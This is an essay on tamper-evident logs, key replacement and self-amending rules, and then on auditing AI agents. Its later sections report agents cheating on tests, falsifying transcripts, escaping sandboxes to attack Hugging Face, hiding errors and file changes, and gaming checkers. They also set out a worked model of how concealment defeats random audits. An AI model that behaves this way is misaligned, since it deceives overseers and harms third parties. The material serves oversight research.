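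Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. They may have taken the word "accepted" as permission and learned from the code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked well unless the record had marked the cheat as accepted, in which case 82% still cheated.

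The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The agents were doing the work rather than auditing it, so the experiments didn't test whether AI auditors would copy each other's verdicts. Even so, they show that one agent's conduct can change another's without any change to either model, and comparing vendors and components would not reveal that.

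A sensible precaution is to hide reviewers' verdicts from each other until all have finished. At the payments company, each reviewer could send the outside firm a hash of its signed report before reading the others, so that any later change to match them would be detectable.

### Mutual audits and disagreements

Suppose the payments company and one of its suppliers agree to audit each other's logs, with no outsider involved. If each can read the other's log but cannot change it, a thief at the payments company needs an accomplice at the supplier, which is better than self-audit. But if each company can also install software on the other's computers to repair them after an attack, each again controls the system that audits it, and a thief can start with whichever system is easier to compromise and use it to alter the other. Wheeler's advice to use a compiler that the suspect one has never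 compiled avoids this kind of circular control.

Even with read-only access, each company has a reason to overlook the other's faults in return for the same treatment. A customer who sees two clean reports cannot tell whether both logs are accurate or the companies are covering for each other, so the customer needs evidence from someone outside both companies.

Someone outside both systems also has to resolve any disagreement between them. If the payments company's log records a deployment by account 12, and the supplier's copy records it under account 47, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With compilers, experts can trace a mismatch back through the source to a particular instruction. If two AI auditors disagree about whether an invoice is suspicious, there may be nothing so definite to trace.

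A third system could break the tie, but it would add cost, and Knight and Leveson's results show that two systems can agree on a wrong answer. The voter that counts the answers is another program that someone can alter, so it needs protection too.

The company could instead stop a payment whenever two systems disagree about it. Stopping is reasonable for a payment that can wait until morning, but not for the controls of an aircraft in flight. It also lets an attacker who controls either system halt the business, and somebody must have the authority to restart it. Ghanem and Al-Bander leave the final opinion on an audit to a named person, who can refuse to give one. To settle a dispute about the log, that person would need a record that neither company could have rewritten, such as a witnessed checkpoint from before the dispute began.

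## How can the top layer be changed when it has to be?

A checkpoint made before a dispute can settle it only while people still trust the checkpoint's signature, and no anchor stays trustworthy forever. Keys leak, custodians retire or die, and makers stop supporting the devices that hold the keys. The mathematics behind a signature can also turn out to be weaker than everyone believed. The top layer therefore needs a replacement procedure, but a thief who can use that procedure can replace the top layer without attacking anything else.

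### Ageing cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered that some of the cryptography securing the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

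The December statements name no algorithms, so the payments company cannot tell from them whether its own log is at risk, and it cannot assume that every newer algorithm is safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no working system was affected. One precaution is to sign important checkpoints with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger has to break both.

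### Renewing an old log

Old signatures can outlive their algorithm if somebody renews them in time. Say the payments company has a checkpoint from March 2024 whose signature algorithm will become breakable in 2030. In 2027 the company sends the checkpoint, its signatures and the public keys needed to check them to a timestamping authority that uses a newer algorithm. The authority signs a hash of the whole bundle together with the date. An auditor in 2032 then works backwards:

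1. The newer algorithm still holds, so the bundle existed in 2027.
2. Nobody could forge the old signature in 2027, so the company really had signed the checkpoint by then.
3. The checkpoint's hash matches the log, so nobody has altered the log since.

A forger in 2032 can sign a fake checkpoint with the old algorithm and date it March 2024, but cannot get a 2027 timestamp for it. Before the newer algorithm also fails, the company has to renew the bundle again, with the 2027 timestamp included.

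The third step depends on the hash function, which can also weaken. If someone can construct a second log with the same hash, the old checkpoint matches both logs, and signing it again does not help. Before that happens, the company has to check the full log against the old checkpoint, rehash every entry with a stronger function, and have the authority timestamp the new hash together with the old checkpoint. A witness that kept only checkpoints cannot do this, because rehashing requires the entries.

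The second step is the weakest because, as with a leaked attestation key, the company may not know when the algorithm stopped being safe. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. If someone forged a checkpoint in 2026, renewal in 2027 would preserve the forgery. A witness that stored the genuine checkpoint in 2024 could still expose the forgery by comparing the two, which requires a reliable copy but no cryptography.

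### Replacing the keys in The Update Framework

The Update Framework is an open specification for securing software updates, and it includes a procedure for replacing the keys at the top. Each device comes with a root file, which lists the root keys, the number of them that must sign, and the keys for lesser jobs such as approving individual updates. When a new root file appears, the device accepts it only if it meets three conditions:

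- A quorum of the keys in the old file has signed it.
- A quorum of the keys in the new file has signed it.
- Its version number is exactly one higher than the old file's.

The old quorum authorises the change. The new quorum's signatures show that the new keyholders have working keys, so the company cannot accidentally hand control to people who are unable to sign.

In the specification's own example, the first file needs two signatures and the second needs three. At the payments company, five directors might hold the original keys:

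| Root file | Keyholders | Signatures required |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Eve | 2 |
| Version 2 | Ana, Ben, Cara, Finn, Gita | 3 |

Dev has retired and Eve has lost a laptop with her key on it. Ana, Ben and Finn can make the change by themselves, because Ana and Ben count towards both quorums. A device that has been switched off for years downloads every intermediate version and checks each against the one before. It ignores the expiry dates of the intermediate versions, but the last version must not have expired.

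A quorum of two out of five also appears as an example in Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, the documentation for a tool built on the framework. It copes much better with loss than with theft:

| What happens to the version 1 keys | Can the company still replace them? | Can a thief replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Three are lost | Yes, with the other two | No |
| Four are lost | No | No |
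| One leaks | Yes | No |
| Two leak | Yes, if two directors still have keys | Yes |

If four keys are lost, updates can continue for a while because the company approves them with other keys. Once the root file expires, devices stop updating and report a possible attack, because they cannot tell whether the company has lost its keys or an intruder is hiding the new file.

A thief who has stolen two keys and can intercept the devices' downloads can send them a new root file that lists only the thief's keys. The directors can sign their own version 2, but each device keeps whichever version it receives first. The specification recommends delivering new root keys by some other route, such as a fresh installation. It also advises assuming that the thief has already taken over the affected machines, and warns that "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible".

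Retired keys can remain dangerous too, because a device still on version 1 will accept a false version 2 from anyone with two of the original keys, even if the company replaced them long ago. The directors should destroy the old keys after signing the new file. Destroying them does not help if the old signature algorithm is broken, because a forger then needs no stolen keys. The devices therefore have to receive the new file before the algorithm is broken.

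Reaching every device can take longer than planned. Microsoft intended to change a root key in its update service for internet-connected devices on 26 August 2025, but postponed the change because customers needed more time to prepare.

The root quorum is also easier to bypass if the updater can update itself. Whoever holds the keys for ordinary updates can then approve a new updater with a different root file.

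### Can a rule govern its own amendment?

At the payments company, two directors' signatures helped to replace the rule that two directors' signatures are enough. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rule can do this. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross argued that it cannot, in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law" (1969). Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

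1. An amendment to the constitution is valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified a new rule, under which an amendment is valid if, and only if, a majority of voters approve it.
3. Therefore the new rule is valid.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, since the two rules differ on which amendments are valid. Ross thought that a legal change is valid only if it follows logically from existing law, so a rule could not authorise its own replacement. He instead put above the constitution an unwritten rule that nobody can amend. This rule requires people to obey the authority that the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely.

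The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964. He saw no conflict, because the old procedure applies only until the new one replaces it. According to Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Ross replied that the statements of the two procedures contradict each other whatever their dates, and that a repealed rule can no longer give its successor authority. The second reply is hard to reconcile with how law works. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) mentions British statutes that are still law in Canada, although Canada no longer recognises Britain's power to legislate for it.

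Hart put a "rule of recognition" at the top of a legal system. This is the test officials use to decide what counts as law. No higher rule authorizes it, and it exists because officials accept and use it.

Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* relies even more heavily on acceptance. In his account, the acceptance of the people and the practice of officials can validate any rule directly, including a new amendment rule. The two parties to a contract can likewise cancel a clause that forbids cancellation, because the contract's authority comes from their agreement. Suber thinks Ross's contradiction is real but that law can tolerate it. His best evidence is that 47 US states had amended their own amendment clauses and no court had struck down any of these changes. He also objects that the only reason to believe in Ross's unwritten rule is that Ross's theory needs it.

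Ratti's *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (2019) finds neither side's answer fully satisfactory. If an amendment rule does not apply to itself, changing it breaks the continuity of the legal order. If it does apply to itself, it grants two different powers, one to change the constitution's other provisions and one to change the test of what belongs to the legal order.

Ross's theory fits software better than it fits law. A device running The Update Framework trusts the current list of keys until a quorum of its keys has signed a new one, then trusts the new list, which is nearly Ross's unwritten rule. But this rule can be changed by replacing the program. And if a thief steals a quorum of keys, the device will accept a list signed by the thief as readily as one signed by the directors. The company then has to persuade its customers to install a new list by hand, and which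 list counts as the real one depends on which one they accept.

### Waiting periods, emergency access and immutability

Some anchors have a waiting period for changes. For example, resolvers wait 30 days before trusting a new root key for the domain name system. The Update Framework has no such delay, so a device accepts a correctly signed root file immediately.

Emergency access lets someone skip the usual approvals. For example, a sealed password might be kept in a safe for when the approvers can't be reached and payments have stopped. Full immutability means nobody can change the rule.

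| Arrangement | Too many keys are lost | A thief has a quorum | The rule contains a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | No help by itself | The owners may notice in time, but their own repair has to wait too | The mistake stays until the wait is over |
| Emergency access | Quick repair | Quick repair, unless the thief also has the emergency password | Quick repair |
| Immutability | Permanent lockout | The thief cannot change the rule, but nobody can replace the stolen keys | The mistake is permanent |

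If the thief and the directors can each cancel the other's changes during a waiting period, the result is deadlock. The payments company could let any one director freeze all changes for three days, while still requiring a quorum and a two-week wait to add a key. A dishonest director could then delay changes but not take control.

Emergency access is usually the easiest path to the top layer, so the company should limit what someone can do with it. If the sealed password can only restore the last approved version of the software, a thief gains little from it unless that version has an exploitable flaw. The password would also be harder to use in secret if each use automatically sent a message to an outside firm.

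Immutability protects customers from a dishonest or coerced owner because the owner cannot change the rule. It works much better for old log entries, which nobody should need to alter, than for keys and programs, which somebody will eventually need to replace.

### The Parity wallet freeze

The company Parity made software wallets for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Its multi-signature wallets required several people to approve a payment. They all depended on one shared program, called a library, which was also on the blockchain.

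Parity put the library in place on 20 July 2017 but did not finish setting it up, so it had no owner and anyone could claim it, according to Proskauer's *When smart contracts are outsmarted*. About three months before the wallets froze, a user recommended completing the set-up. On 6 November a user called devops199 claimed ownership and ran the library's self-destruct function, which deleted the library and left the wallets unable to send any money.

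Sophos quotes Parity's count of 587 frozen wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. The ether was worth about $160 million, according to CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze*. Nobody had stolen the money, and the owners still had their keys, but they could not connect their wallets to a replacement library.

Parity intended the library to be permanent, but left in two functions that let a stranger take it over and delete it. Immutability then kept Parity from repairing the damage. The only remedy left was to change Ethereum itself, which required the agreement of the people who run its computers. They did not agree, so the ether stayed frozen. Many had a reason to refuse, since a blockchain is a less dependable anchor for everyone else if its users rewrite the rules to recover one group's money.

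### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

Companies face the same choice when they write their own constitutions. On 26 October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

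The fullest public account of who can amend it is older than the filing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three routes:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on an amendment.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

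The stockholders' route is meant as a safeguard against the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, a supermajority of investors likewise has a power of termination. On these accounts, a large enough group of stockholders sits above the trust, which sits above the board.

The required size of the group is harder to establish. In early October, before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust agreement was not public. The company's certificate of incorporation was public, but it gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had reached a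 similar conclusion about an earlier version of the certificate.

The new share structure makes these details more important. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, nobody can amend the trust by that route without them, but if not, a few large investors might be enough. The trust's majority on the board also depends on the trustees filling their seats. In early October they could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant, so their directors had three of the six votes and the chief executive could break a tie.

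## What changes when the audited system is an AI agent?

Directors and trustees change a top layer by signing or voting, which takes time and usually has witnesses. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses each step and carries it out, for instance by editing a file or running a command. It can search for a way around a layer for days without stopping, and it starts with permissions somebody has given it.

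An AI agent usually acts with its operator's permissions. If an engineer at the payments company asks an agent to fix a bug, the log will show a deployment from her account, whether she or the agent decided to make it. Giving agents their own accounts would distinguish their actions from hers, but an auditor would still need to know what she had asked the agent to do.

An agent that writes code may also be able to change any log stored where it works, and even its own settings, as the flaw in GitHub Copilot allowed. Companies increasingly have agents write and review the logging software too. Suppose one agent, asked to tidy up that software, removes a field that looks redundant, and a second agent approves the change. Every later entry will lack that field, even though nobody has tampered with the log and every hash is correct.

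Agents also write accounts of their own work, which are weak evidence. In one training exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its task summaries to tell future versions of the model to hide errors, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that individual cases do not show how common this behaviour is. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's purchasing example, an agent that certifies its own monthly results gets the lowest grade, because nothing links its statement to what happened.

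When several agents share a job, the evidence is also scattered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each agent's log can be readable while no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

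The agents tampered with records because they expected something to read them. Each had to submit a string of characters, called a flag, to prove it had broken into a program. They worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But a published paper about the test led them to believe that an automatic scorer would read the transcript of each run, which records the agent's reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

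Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. According to OpenAI's own report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

The agents tried to falsify three kinds of record, with different results:

| Record | What the investigators found | What could expose a change |
|---|---|---|
| Logs inside an agent's own environment | Agents altered some of them | A copy kept elsewhere |
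| Transcripts as the system wrote them | False entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 | A separate record of which commands really ran |
| Transcripts after the system had written them | Attempts, but no success that the investigators saw | A checkpoint from before the change |

The altered logs did little damage to the evidence, because the transcripts did not come from them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents realised this and some tried anyway.

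The false entries are harder to guard against. The transcript showed one command while the agent was running another, so the record was wrong from the moment the system wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved these entries unchanged, and a witness would have countersigned them.

All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR expects the true share of affected transcripts to be somewhat higher than 7%, because its search missed several cases it knew about. It also argues that if agents had completely hidden large changes, some half-successful attempts should have turned up, and it found none. That argument is reasonable if every agent has to learn by trial and error, but it is less convincing when agents share finished tools, as these did, because agents that use the tools later can skip the half-successful attempts.

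OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read some other record, or if OpenAI meant only changes made after a log was written. Neither report settles the matter, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

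Both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than automatic graders. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false entry misleads a human reader whether or not the agent intended it to. The problem is not confined to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a case in which the model kept its file changes out of the Git history.

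### What the outside investigators could check

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

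METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and worked from what the company supplied:

- About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.
- A later, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for agents that had used the main message board.
- About 1.2 million entries from that board, which METR pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

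OpenAI had selected the first set for signs of wrongdoing, so it could not show how typical the behaviour was. After METR pointed out the set's limits, OpenAI supplied a second one, which was much better because it was selected by a simple rule that did not depend on whether an agent had joined the attack.

METR also tested whether transcripts were missing. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so it estimated that they recorded a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

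A test like this can show that nothing large is missing, but it can easily overlook a small gap. Suppose 70 of 70,000 messages came from agents whose transcripts OpenAI had not supplied. A random sample of 100 messages would miss all 70 about nine times out of ten. The test also cannot detect an agent that never wrote to the board.

METR also relied on OpenAI for several other points. It saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service that the agents had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI told METR that the change erased the earlier messages and that no critical steps were missing from the period before it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut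 the model down.

Agents could have changed the messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator powers over computers that ran it. METR had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule this out, though it thought it unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it. A hash of the board taken on 13 July and stored outside OpenAI would have shown whether anyone later changed the messages posted by then.

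The investigators also had too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits worth about $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the resulting worry about whether one AI was telling the truth about what another had done. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, so it was partly auditing itself.

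METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any. An unrelated model would have reduced the risk of shared blind spots, but the correlations between AI judges suggest that some risk would have remained.

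Some of the best evidence came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. The agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so its records were not entirely safe either, but a false history would have had to be consistent across both companies' records.

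OpenAI could have acted sooner on its own records. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

One critic of the two reports argues that nobody can now prove that the transcripts are complete, that no entry has changed, or that the commands shown are the ones that ran. The critic is right that this can't be proved, but the matching evidence from Hugging Face is still strong for the main events. The critic proposes having the component that carries out an agent's commands sign each record with a key the agent cannot reach, and linking the records in a hash chain. This would have made the false entries much harder to produce, but it would not prove that the records are complete, because an agent might bypass that component, as it might any recorder.

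### When random audits deter

Nobody can read every transcript closely, so a company might check a random few and punish any cheating severely. Economists have long argued that a large enough penalty can make up for rare inspections. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) ask whether this works on an agent that can alter the evidence.

In their model an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and if it cheats, it also chooses how much to conceal. The company decides how often to audit and how large the penalty is. With people, the size of a penalty is limited by what they own and by whether they would still accept the job. A company training an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. Rare audits can then deter every type of agent, provided that three conditions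 hold:

- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot find out beforehand whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

A small case with invented numbers shows how this works. An agent has a task that it can't solve honestly. Stopping earns 0 points and cheating gains 10. If an audit detects the cheating, the agent loses 100. It has three ways to cheat:

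| Way of cheating | Cost of concealment | Chance that an audit detects it | Expected points if the audit rate is *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 0 | 100% | 10 − 100*p* |
| With light concealment | 2 | 40% | 8 − 40*p* |
| With heavy concealment | 6 | 10% | 4 − 10*p* |

The agent picks whichever option earns it most:

| Audit rate | Openly | Light | Heavy | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
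|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 7.2 | 3.8 | Cheats openly | 2% |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 3 | Conceals lightly | 4% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | 2 | Conceals heavily | 2% |
| 45% | −35 | −10 | −0.5 | Stops | Not applicable |

Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% halves the chance of catching the agent, because the agent switches to heavier concealment. Someone who counted only detected cases would think cheating had halved, even though the agent was cheating just as often. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing can have this effect on any agent it fails to deter. Harm to other people can also rise, because concealment may itself involve damaging something.

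The audit rate needed to stop all cheating is the largest value, across the ways of cheating, of

(gain − cost of concealment) ÷ (chance of detection × penalty)

For heavy concealment, the required audit rate is 4 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 40%, higher than for the other two. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the required rate to 4%, so audits can be rare if the penalty is severe.

Now suppose the agent can also erase the evidence completely, but loses 7 points by doing so. Cheating then gains it a net 3 points, however often the company audits and however large the penalty is, because an audit finds nothing and the chance of detection in the formula is zero.

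The company could make agents lose more than 10 points for erasing the record, or make the record impossible to erase. It could also give 4 points to an agent that stops. Cheating would then earn an agent only 6 points more than stopping, less than the 7 points it would lose by erasing the record. With the original penalty of 100, auditing slightly more than 10% of tasks would deter the other kinds of cheating. Gans and Holden also suggest rewarding agents for stopping. This is probably cheaper than building a perfect log, but the company must ensure that agents don't stop on tasks they could have solved.

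Audits fail in a different way when the agent knows about them in advance. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to learn whether the company will audit its task, then cheats openly only if it won't. The agent earns 10 × (1 − *p*) − 2 on average, which stays above zero until the company audits 80% of tasks. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because the agent never cheats on an audited task. At the payments company, the outside firm could prevent this by drawing the sample only after the agents have finished and the firm has received the log's checkpoint.

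Gans and Holden apply the conditions to the Hugging Face incident. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. Cheating was therefore never worse than stopping on a task with no honest solution. Agents that thought they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. Because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, the agents could also benefit from investigating how it worked.

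Gans and Holden think the evidence of the main violation withstood the attempts that investigators observed, so the conditions that failed were the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit draw. That conclusion assumes investigators missed no successful attempts, but METR could not rule out that they had.

The model also assumes that agents weigh rewards and penalties correctly. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change what an agent prefers. They add that an agent may bear no concealment cost if it uses the company's computers to hide its cheating. Setting the concealment costs in the example to zero makes both concealed ways of cheating harder to deter. With the original penalty, heavy concealment would then benefit the agent unless the company audited every task.

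Deterrence can also wear off. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident and notes that agents who saw others attack for days without consequence would come to expect none. Some audits therefore have to catch an agent misbehaving, and other agents have to learn of it. The paper's other main remedy is to keep the record where an agent can't reach it, whatever the agent discovers. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) discusses a related danger, that penalties in training can select for models that conceal their misbehaviour rather than models that behave well.

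As one of its reforms, OpenAI has expanded automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says the system would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true of agents that discussed their plans openly and did not expect this kind of monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring could push agents to use secret codes, and that a model's written reasoning does not always match what it does. OpenAI would therefore need to compare the reasoning with action logs that the agents can't write to.

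### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some researchers build agents that improve their own code, so the agent makes the changes that an auditor would want to trace. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent produces modified versions of itself, and the better ones become parents of further versions. The score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50% while the underlying AI model stayed the same. The evaluation, the archive of versions and the rule for choosing parents were outside the code that the agents could edit.

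This did not fully protect the evaluation. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers that the checking program looked for. The checker was out of the agent's reach, but it relied on output from the agent's own code. The archive of versions let the researchers see what had changed.

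Later systems have kept a similar division. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) judges a version of an agent by how well its descendants perform, but the scores come from outside tests. Hyperagents (2026) lets agents rewrite both the code that does the work and the procedure that proposes changes, but its main experiments kept the evaluation and the method for choosing parent versions fixed. If agents could also edit the evaluation, a rising score could mean either that they had become better at the task or that they had made the test easier.
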